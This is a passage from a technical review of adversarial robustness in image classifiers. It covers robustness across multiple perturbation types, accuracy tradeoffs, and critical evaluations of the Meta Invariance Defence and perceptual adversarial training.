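None of this helps if the attacker makes a different kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of change and tested them on others. The three kinds were l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, l1 changes of up to about 7.8, and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all values, so the l1 limit was enough to switch seven of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 4/255 gives an l1 distance of about 48, so an attacker limited by l1 has to concentrate on part of the image.

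They also tried two ways of training on several kinds of change at once. The "max" strategy makes one altered image of each kind and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The "average" strategy trains on all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. The last two columns give union accuracy, where an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of change.

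| Training | l-infinity only | l-infinity or l1 | l-infinity or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| l1 | 53.4 | 53.1 | |
| Rotation | 0.0 | | 0.0 |
| Both kinds, average | | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both kinds, max | | 61.1 | 65.7 |

A network trained on l-infinity changes is 71.0% accurate against those changes but 16.4% accurate once the attacker may also use l1 changes. Training on both kinds recovers much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. A network trained only on l1 changes scored 66.2% against them, so a network that matched each specialist against its own kind of change could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, about five points more than the max strategy achieved. The networks trained on both kinds classified every altered training image correctly but failed to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that they memorised more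 because they could not learn features that withstand both kinds of change.

Defending against each kind of change separately still leaves a classifier vulnerable to combinations of them. When the attacker could combine a partial rotation with a partial l-infinity change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining l-infinity and l1 changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

The results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on l-infinity, l1 and l2 changes together. The networks seemed robust to attacks that used gradients, but attacks without gradients cut their accuracy to about 50%. The cause was gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors. Most pixels in MNIST are exactly 0, and the networks had learned to ignore any value below the l-infinity budget of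 0.3. An l1 or l2 attack can push a black pixel past that threshold, which an l-infinity attack can't, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD can't use it to find the larger changes that would work. Mądry and colleagues report the same effect in a later version of their paper, where PGD greatly overestimated their MNIST network's robustness to l2 changes. Training on a strong attack therefore doesn't protect against gradient masking when the attacker can make different kinds of changes from those used in training.

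### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no training could close this kind of shortfall, although better training might close the five-point one on CIFAR-10. They use an artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues introduced in 2018, with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Every input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak, noisy features, each with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Since η equals α/√d for some constant α, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class when d is large, but the sum of all d weak features can predict it reliably.

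An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, but that budget is far too small to flip the strong feature. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can switch the strong feature between +1 and −1 without changing the weak ones.

An input of class +1 after the l-infinity attack follows the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the l1 attack. In both, the strong feature is +1 with probability p and the weak features have a mean of −η. Any classifier's accuracy on one therefore equals its error rate on the other, and the same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, the error is at least 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

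Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes and rotations. They caution that distributions like this one are much simpler than real images. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, so the conflict there is far from total.

### Later work on several kinds of change

Both strategies need a separate attack for every kind of change, so the computation grows with the number of kinds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced a single search, called MSD, that computes a candidate step for each distance and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The procedure in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) takes even less computation because it picks one distance at random for each batch of images.

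*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several sets of parameters instead of one. Zhang and Wang train one network on l1 changes and another on l-infinity changes, then connect them by a curve through parameter space and train the curve so that the networks along it are also robust. Networks near each end stay robust to the type of change used to train that end, while those in between are the most robust to l2 changes. Several of these networks become "experts" that share most of their layers, and a small router selects between them for each image. Compared with the strongest earlier method, this raised union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity changes by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and by 2.13 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

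Some union accuracy results are not comparable because papers define "union" differently. *S2O* (2026), which reports the best union accuracy for CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, counts an image only if the network withstands all three kinds of change. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies, which is a less strict measure. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment with l-infinity and l1 changes, the same network scored 64.1% on the average and 61.1% on the stricter measure.

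Networks trained only on l-infinity changes still lose a lot of robustness when the attacker can choose the distance. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten such networks from RobustBench and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Architecture also affects this loss. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained only on l-infinity changes and found that small adjustments to the architecture, mainly in how the network first processes the image, improved robustness to l1 and l2 changes even more than to l-infinity ones.

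Robustness also doesn't transfer symmetrically between kinds of change. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that alter properties such as colour. When a CIFAR-10 network already robust to l-infinity changes was trained further on pixel-distance attacks, it became more robust to most semantic attacks, but further training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce its robustness to small pixel changes. Adding attacks to the training pool can therefore weaken a defence against attacks it already handled, which is one reason other researchers have tried using perceptual distances or continuing to train as new attacks appear.

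### The leaderboard and the remaining gap

On 2 April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, was 73.71%. The network that achieved it, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard test, but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the modification found errors that AutoAttack missed and lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

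Researchers usually test ImageNet networks at half that budget, 4/255. The strongest of four leading networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) had an accuracy of 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, measured on a sample of 1,000. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images.

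Those figures suggest that scale helps, and Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for ideal synthetic data, reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth as much. The formula also helped them spend computation better, and a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about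 one point on the same training budget. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is risky, and the estimate applies to the training methods and architectures of the time.

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the 2,629 test images that the team's best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. Excluding these raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images can explain the ceiling, but not why networks are so far below it. The human sample was also very small and drawn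 from the team itself, and the attack had targeted the network rather than people.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation for the gap. They study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. Such a wide set lies close to almost every image, so a small change can move almost any image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would make a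 network robust.

Training larger models on more data also gives some robustness without adversarial training, though mostly against weaker attacks. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on random changes, masks, image corruptions and similar alterations. Ten times more training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. None of these attacks used the model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence about the gap on RobustBench.

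### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that such a loss can be unavoidable, using the artificial problem with strong and weak features as their example. If α is 3, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.87% of the time, but an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse all of those features and reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

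No combination of the features avoids this conflict, because the attacker controls the ones that provide the last few points of accuracy. If a classifier has a clean error of δ, its robust accuracy in this problem is at most δ × p/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image collections lack this structure. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10, and found that they were more than twice the usual budgets. At that separation, an image moved by at most ε is still nearer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that stored all the images and returned the class of the nearest one would therefore be both accurate and robust. In the artificial problem, however, the attack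 moves inputs of one class to where inputs of the other class normally lie.

The two results are compatible because one concerns a particular distribution and the other concerns photographs. Yang and colleagues show that a suitable classifier exists for the images they measured, but the separation doesn't guarantee that training will find one that also handles new images, as a useful classifier must. They attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods and poor generalisation. If they are right, better methods could reduce it.

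Results on CIFAR-10 mostly support them. The leading robust network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which is 6.5 points higher than that of the network from Mądry and colleagues, and its robust accuracy is nearly 30 points higher. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, so the remaining loss seems to be about one point. That comparison favours the robust network, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier at about 100%, which is about six points above the robust network's. *VanillaBench* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing robust networks both with the best ordinary classifiers and with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

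## Meta Invariance Defence: training on some attacks and testing on others

Training a network on more attacks helps it resist those attacks, but defenders also want it to resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Meta Invariance Defence (MID), which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, trains for this directly. It repeatedly leaves one attack out, updates the network on the others, and checks whether the update also helped against the one left out. This is meant to make the network rely on attack-invariant features, which stay the same whichever attack altered the image. Zhang and colleagues compare this to how people recognise a face with an unfamiliar expression.

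The approach comes from domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources and must then work on a source it has never seen. MID treats each attack as a source.

### The teacher and the student

MID uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher consists of an encoder that turns an image into features, a classifier that turns the features into a prediction, and a decoder that turns the features back into an image. It learns to classify and rebuild clean images, then stays fixed. The student is a second encoder with the same architecture as the teacher's, trained on altered images. The finished defence combines the student with the teacher's classifier.

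Three losses guide the student:

- Adversarial consistency compares the student's features for the altered image with the teacher's features for the clean one.
- Cyclic consistency rebuilds an image from the student's features with the teacher's decoder, runs it through the teacher's encoder, and compares the result with the teacher's features for the clean image.
- Label consistency is the cross-entropy between the prediction on the altered image and the true class.

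The first two losses turn the features into probability distributions and measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With E for an encoder, D for the decoder, and s and t for student and teacher, they are

adversarial consistency = KL( p(E_t(x)) ‖ p(E_s(x_adv)) )

cyclic consistency = KL( p(E_t(x)) ‖ p(E_t(D_t(E_s(x_adv)))) )

The cyclic loss should penalise any trace of the perturbation that remains in the student's features, because the decoder would reproduce it in the rebuilt image. Zhang and colleagues do not use this loss on ImageNet.

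### One training step

The attacks available for training form the attack pool. Zhang and colleagues' pool contains PGD and MIM, each in an untargeted and a targeted version, along with clean images. MIM is another name for MI-FGSM, the relative of PGD that adds momentum. An untargeted attack looks for any error, while a targeted attack tries to make the classifier return one particular wrong class. One training step runs as follows:

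1. Choose one attack at random to leave out, such as untargeted MIM.
2. Compute the three losses on images from the remaining attacks.
3. Take a trial gradient step, which gives a temporary copy of the student.
4. Compute the same losses for the temporary copy on images from the attack left out.
5. Add the two results together, and use the gradient of the sum to update the original student.

The left-out attack changes from step to step, so the student eventually trains on all four attacks in the pool. Zhang and colleagues therefore count all four as known and use other attacks for the final test.

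A Taylor expansion shows what the trial step adds. Write J_a for the loss on the training attacks, J_b for the loss on the attack left out, g_a and g_b for their gradients, and α for the size of the trial step. If α is small,

J_a(θ) + J_b(θ − αg_a) ≈ J_a(θ) + J_b(θ) − α(g_a · g_b)

The first two terms are ordinary training on all the attacks. The last term favours parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that helps against one group of attacks also helps against the other. Suppose the network has two parameters, g_a is (1, 2) and α is 0.1. If g_b is (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the trial step lowers the loss on the left-out attack by about 0.4. If g_b is (−2, −1), the same step raises that loss by about 0.4.

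Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, had already used the same kind of step and the same expansion for domain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues describe the last term as maximising the cosine similarity of the gradients, but Li and colleagues point out that this is exact only for gradients of length 1. A dot product can also grow if the gradients get longer.

The expansion covers only attacks in the pool. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the full objective, which involves second derivatives, leads to flatter minima, where a small shift in the input changes the loss less. This is plausible, but it doesn't bound the loss under a new attack. The simulated test is also easy, because each attack the step leaves out is closely related to one it keeps.

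### Results on held-out attacks

Zhang and colleagues held out FGSM, BIM, C&W, JSMA and AutoAttack. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, and JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent, beside those of the adversarially trained networks in the same paper. Attacks are untargeted unless marked, and there is no JSMA result for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, MID | ImageNet, adversarial training | ImageNet, MID |
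|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.24 | 64.48 | 81.55 | 79.56 |
| PGD (in pool) | 57.70 | 69.88 | 41.52 | 46.17 |
| PGD, targeted (in pool) | 53.22 | 66.47 | 42.77 | 48.61 |
| MIM (in pool) | 57.45 | 68.08 | 53.68 | 59.21 |
| FGSM | 35.72 | 41.63 | 47.10 | 67.91 |
| BIM | 70.77 | 62.24 | 54.82 | 68.62 |
| C&W | 63.18 | 64.42 | 54.16 | 59.80 |
| AutoAttack | 50.88 | 53.29 | 51.09 | 53.60 |
| JSMA, targeted | 56.92 | 65.70 | – | – |

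On CIFAR-10, MID's average lead over adversarial training is 8.7 points on the four attacks in the pool and 3.6 points on the eight held-out ones, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. On ImageNet, the lead is larger on the held-out attacks, at 10.8 points compared with 7.5 on those in the pool. The CIFAR-10 comparison depends partly on a doubtful figure for adversarial training's accuracy under BIM, which the paper reports as 70.77% in its main results but 55.77% in a later experiment. With the lower figure, MID's lead on held-out attacks would be 5.5 points.

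Some of the gain comes from training on four attacks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on the pooled attacks without the trial step, the teacher or the consistency losses, and it reached 50.24% under AutoAttack. Adding the trial step raised this to 52.43%, and the full method reached 53.29%. The average over the seven held-out attacks in this comparison rose from 48.5% to 53.5% with the trial step and to 55.8% with the full method. The trial step accounts for most of the improvement over pooled training, though the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

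### How new the held-out attacks were

Most of the held-out attacks are closely related to PGD. BIM is nearly identical to PGD but lacks its random start. Carlini and colleagues note this similarity when they advise researchers against testing with many near-copies of one attack. FGSM is a single step of the same search, and AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD. Only two of the five, C&W and JSMA, work very differently.

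Related attacks can still change images in distinguishable ways. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to identify which of nine attacks had altered a CIFAR-10 image. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing, even though several of the attacks used the same distance measure and budget. Holding out a relative of PGD is therefore a real test, but it provides little evidence about robustness to other kinds of change.

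Zhang and colleagues also tested MID against six less common attacks on CIFAR-10, and it beat adversarial training on all of them, usually by two to four points. MID's accuracy was 50.41% on stAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, though the paper later gives 64.61% for what seems to be the same test. Against AdvDrop, which removes information from the image, MID's accuracy was only 16.31%, compared with 12.58% for adversarial training.

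One possible reason is the kind of feature that MID learns. Images decoded from the student's features look like slightly blurred versions of the originals, so Zhang and colleagues suggested that the attack-invariant features are mostly low-frequency, meaning the coarse shapes left when fine detail is filtered out. In their tests, an undefended network classified heavily filtered clean and altered images about equally well, and its accuracy on the two differed only as finer detail returned. However, the attacks in that experiment could alter fine detail. An attacker who knew that a defence relied on coarse shapes could try to change those instead.

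### Signs that the attacks were not worst-case

MID's CIFAR-10 accuracy is higher under untargeted PGD (69.88%) than on clean images (64.48%), which could not happen with a worst-case attack. Three other patterns in the results suggest that the attacks were far from worst-case.

First, FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, to 41.63%. One of Carlini and colleagues' basic checks is that an attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.

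Nine of the twelve attacks also lowered MID's CIFAR-10 accuracy further when Zhang and colleagues transferred altered images from a substitute network than when they used the supposedly white-box versions. AutoAttack images made on a different architecture, DenseNet169, reduced accuracy to 23.56%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this happened because attacks suit some models better than others and because MID had trained only on white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, because the defence may be masking its gradients.

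C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the network it runs on. The targeted version reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0% but left MID's at 64.48%, exactly the same as on clean images. An attack run on MID itself would be expected to lower its accuracy at least slightly, but images that only just fool another network might have no effect on MID.

The paper describes the teacher generating the altered test images, which then stay fixed, but elsewhere it describes white-box attacks applied directly to "the target model". These descriptions are compatible if the target model is the undefended network, and Zhang and colleagues call an ordinary ResNet18 the target network for CIFAR-10. On that reading, all the white-box results come from a static attack, and nobody has tested MID with an attack that uses MID's gradients. If the attacks did run on MID itself, the same patterns would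 point to gradient masking or a faulty attack.

Accuracy could also rise above the clean score through label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect with FGSM but not with multi-step attacks, probably because their changes are more varied, so it is unlikely to explain the result for a fresh PGD attack. But if the same fixed teacher produced the images for both training and testing, the student could have learned to recognise the teacher's characteristic perturbations. Three of the four attacks on which MID does better than on clean images are in the training pool, which fits this explanation. The network trained on the pooled attacks without MID's additions also does better under PGD (68.91%) than on clean images (65.77%), so the trial step is not the cause.

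Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so MID's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 23.56%, assuming the DenseNet169 images kept to the same budget. The adversarially trained network scored 7.11% on those images, so MID may still be the better of the two.

### The budget and the comparison network

Zhang and colleagues state a default budget of 0.3 and give no separate values for their eight datasets. On MNIST, 0.3 is the usual l-infinity budget. For colour images scaled from 0 to 1, it would be almost ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 19 times the usual 4/255 on ImageNet. An attacker could turn every value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey and move the remaining values into the range from 0.3 to 0.7. It is hard to believe any classifier would keep a robust accuracy of 53% on CIFAR-10 under those conditions.

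The actual budget for colour images may have been smaller, or the 0.3 may refer to images on a different scale. Either way, the AutoAttack result of 53.29% is not comparable to RobustBench scores, which come from attacks run directly on each defence with a known budget.

The adversarially trained network also seems atypical. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.24% on clean images and 13.88% on PGD images made on a substitute network. The network from Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% on PGD images made on an ordinary network. A larger budget or training on a fixed set of altered images instead of fresh ones could explain the difference. MID's lead over this adversarially trained network is therefore weak evidence that it would beat well-executed adversarial training.

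### What changes with the pool

When Zhang and colleagues removed the targeted attacks from the pool, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 66.47% to 25.01% under targeted PGD and from 45.12% to 20.99% under targeted MIM. The targeted and untargeted versions of an attack can search the same perturbation set and differ only in the error they are meant to cause. A network with a low worst-case loss over that set would resist both. This one failed against attacks that were new only in their aim, so the features it had learned were not attack-invariant in any strong sense.

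In the CIFAR-10 results (in per cent), enlarging the pool of training attacks improves robustness to some held-out attacks but lowers clean accuracy. The DDN and FAB attacks both search for the smallest change to an image that causes an error.

| Pool | Clean | AutoAttack | DDN | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and MIM | 64.48 | 53.29 | 54.71 | 55.37 |
| With FGSM added | 60.71 | 53.88 | 58.58 | 59.40 |
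| With FGSM and BIM added | 58.42 | 54.00 | 58.46 | 59.41 |

Adding FGSM raised the DDN and FAB scores by about four points. Adding BIM as well barely changed those scores, as one would expect from an attack so similar to PGD, but lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on three of PGD, MIM, BIM and FGSM and tested on the fourth. When they held out FGSM, the CIFAR-10 network scored 69.56% under attack and 58.11% on clean images. In the main results, where they also held out FGSM, MID scored only 41.63% against it. The pools of training attacks differed slightly, but BIM had little effect in the other experiment, so it is unlikely to explain the 28-point difference.

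A stronger teacher doesn't reliably help either. Replacing the ResNet18 teacher with ResNet50 raised accuracy under targeted PGD, which is in the pool, from 66.47% to 74.13%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, which is outside it, from 53.29% to 46.98%.

MID is also slow to train. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 2,530 seconds, compared with 590 seconds for adversarial training. Pooled training without the trial step took 2,300 seconds, so most of the extra time seems to come from generating images from several attacks.

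### An earlier search for attack-invariant features

Three years before MID, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) took a different approach to learning such features in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*. Their defence, ARN, cleans the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier. An encoder turns the altered image into features, and a second network, the attack discriminator, predicts from them which attack was used. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator rate every attack as equally likely, while a decoder learns to rebuild the clean image from the features. Another loss pulls the features from every attack towards the same Gaussian distribution, to help with attacks unlike those in training. Removing this loss noticeably weakened ARN against an attack that moves pixels.

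Zhou and colleagues trained ARN on two versions of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One test used BPDA, which runs the image through the cleaning network but leaves that network out when computing the gradient. This raised ARN's error rate under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 38.66% to 60.47%. On MNIST, an attacker with a copy of the cleaning network raised the error rate under targeted PGD from 1.29% to 58.52%. These results are much worse than ARN's headline figures, but they better show what the defence can withstand.

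Zhang and colleagues report that MID has the best average and worst-case accuracy of all the defences they compared, but their MNIST results do not support either claim well. MID's lowest accuracy there is 58.76%, under JSMA, while ARN's lowest is 83.25%. The reported averages are 94.77% for MID and 94.75% for ARN, but only ARN's includes accuracy on clean images. Over the twelve attacks alone, ARN averages 95.00%, slightly ahead of MID. Including clean images for both would put MID ahead, at about 95.1%, but the clean accuracy listed for ARN may come from the wrong dataset. Zhang and colleagues list 91.79%, while Zhou and colleagues report 98.84% on MNIST and 91.79% on CIFAR-10. Using 98.84% would raise ARN's average to about 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues give ARN a clean accuracy of only 61.82%, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 91.79%. The two papers used different classifiers,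 which may account for part of the gap.

### Scoring the worst attack on each image

Ibrahim and colleagues also treat attacks as domains, but they use a simpler training method and a stricter test. They train on several attacks and penalise the variance in loss between them, which discourages the network from doing well on some attacks at the expense of others. In testing, they run the attacks directly on the defended network and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

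On this test, their best CIFAR-10 network scored 23.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. The same network averaged 51.5% over the nine attacks, so averaging made it look more than twice as robust. Zhang and colleagues' averages and lowest single-attack scores can also overstate robustness, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

The penalty also helped against two other kinds of attack that were not used in training. Accuracy under stAdv was 31.8%, compared with 12.1% for a network trained only on l-infinity PGD, and accuracy under an attack that changes colours was 63.5%, compared with 50.5%. Clean accuracy was lower, at 76.8% instead of 80.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that their results guarantee nothing about attacks they did not test.

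Later researchers still test defences on attacks left out of training, often using ready-made images. *MAPE* (2026) tests its defence on transferred images from FGSM, BIM and two newer attacks, all absent from its training, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The *MAD* benchmark supplies ready-made images from 30 types of attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This range is much wider than in MID's main test, but ready-made images cannot be adapted to the defence being tested. The survey *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* treats robustness to attacks totally different from those in training as the stronger form of generalisation.

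Nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of MID. A re-evaluation would be fairly simple, because the finished defence is an ordinary encoder and classifier, and an attacker can compute gradients through both. Running AutoAttack directly on that network at 8/255 would show how much of the 53.29% remains.

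## Perceptual adversarial training and the ImageNet-UA test

Most of MID's held-out attacks made the same kinds of change as the attacks in its training pool. A defender who expects other kinds of change can train on a much larger perturbation set. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried this with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which aims to cover every change that people would not notice.

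### A set defined by what people can see

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance, d*(x, x'), which measures how different two images look to a person. The ideal perturbation set contains every image x' for which d*(x, x') is at most ε*, the point at which people begin to notice a difference. The set includes nearly all the usual small l-infinity and l2 changes, as well as slight warping and recolouring. A sticker on a road sign falls outside it because people can see the sticker, even though it doesn't change the sign's meaning.

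Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that another team published in 2018. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce inside an image classifier:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of every layer. A layer is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
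2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list, φ(x). The LPIPS distance is the straight-line distance between φ(x) and φ(x').

If a position has only two activations, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling them to (6, 8) gives the same result, so it adds nothing to the distance. Swapping them to (4, 3) gives (0.8, 0.6), which is about 0.28 from the original result. LPIPS therefore depends on the mix of features at each position, not their overall strength.

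The network that defines the distance can be the classifier being trained (the "self-bounded" version) or a separate network, for which Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet, an older image classifier.

### Attacking and training under LPIPS

PGD's usual step doesn't suit LPIPS, because the cost of a step depends on how far it moves the activations. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) therefore uses a matrix J, which records how each value in φ responds to each pixel value, and steps in the direction

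(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L

If two pixel values affect the loss equally but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to one of them, the step changes the other 100 times as much. Computing the inverse exactly would take too long on real images, so PPGD approximates both the step and the return to the allowed set.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

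(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x') − ε)

The penalty is zero within the LPIPS budget ε and grows outside it. LPA adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial example within the budget.

PAT uses the same min-max objective as ordinary adversarial training but limits perturbations by LPIPS distance instead of l-infinity distance. It generates training images with a faster form of LPA that doesn't search over λ and may exceed the distance limit. Exceeding the limit would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. PAT takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training.

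In the self-bounded version, the perturbation set changes as the network learns. More sensitive activations would shrink the set, which could in principle lower the loss. But each update treats the altered images as fixed, so training doesn't directly optimise for this.

### How closely LPIPS matches human sight

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and answered whether they were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack, including PPGD and LPA, at three strengths each. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers also saw some identical pairs and called only 4.1% of them different.

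The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated strongly with the share of its image pairs that workers called different (r = 0.94 with AlexNet). Even LPIPS distances from an untrained network matched the workers' answers better than l2 distances did. These correlations compare averages for whole attacks, so they don't show that LPIPS is reliable for every image, and an attacker can exploit any image on which it fails.

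### Robustness to attacks left out of training

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with the same architecture. StAdv moves pixels and ReColorAdv changes colours. Union accuracy here covers l-infinity, l2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The "All four, max" network trains on whichever of these attacks gives the highest loss.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
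|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, max | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

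PAT with AlexNet has the highest union accuracy, although it was trained on none of the four attacks. It even beat the networks trained on StAdv and ReColorAdv against those same attacks, where they scored 53.9% and 65.0%. But its l-infinity accuracy is 20 points below that of the network trained on l-infinity changes, and its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. The self-bounded version keeps more clean accuracy, but its union accuracy is only half a point above that of the network trained on all four attacks. Its main advantages over that network are that it needs no knowledge of the attacks and takes a quarter of the training time.

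PAT did better on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Laidlaw and colleagues used the human study to make the attacks about equally noticeable, and added an attack that alters an image's JPEG-compressed form. Self-bounded PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5% over the five attacks, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l-infinity training. Clean accuracy was 72.6% for self-bounded PAT, 75.3% for l2 training, 81.7% for l-infinity training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

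Equally noticeable attacks can differ widely from one another in l-infinity and l2 distance but tend to have similar LPIPS distances. An l-infinity set would need a huge budget to cover slight warping, and training on that set would ruin the classifier. An LPIPS set can cover both warping and small pixel changes with a moderate budget.

### When the distance is a neural network

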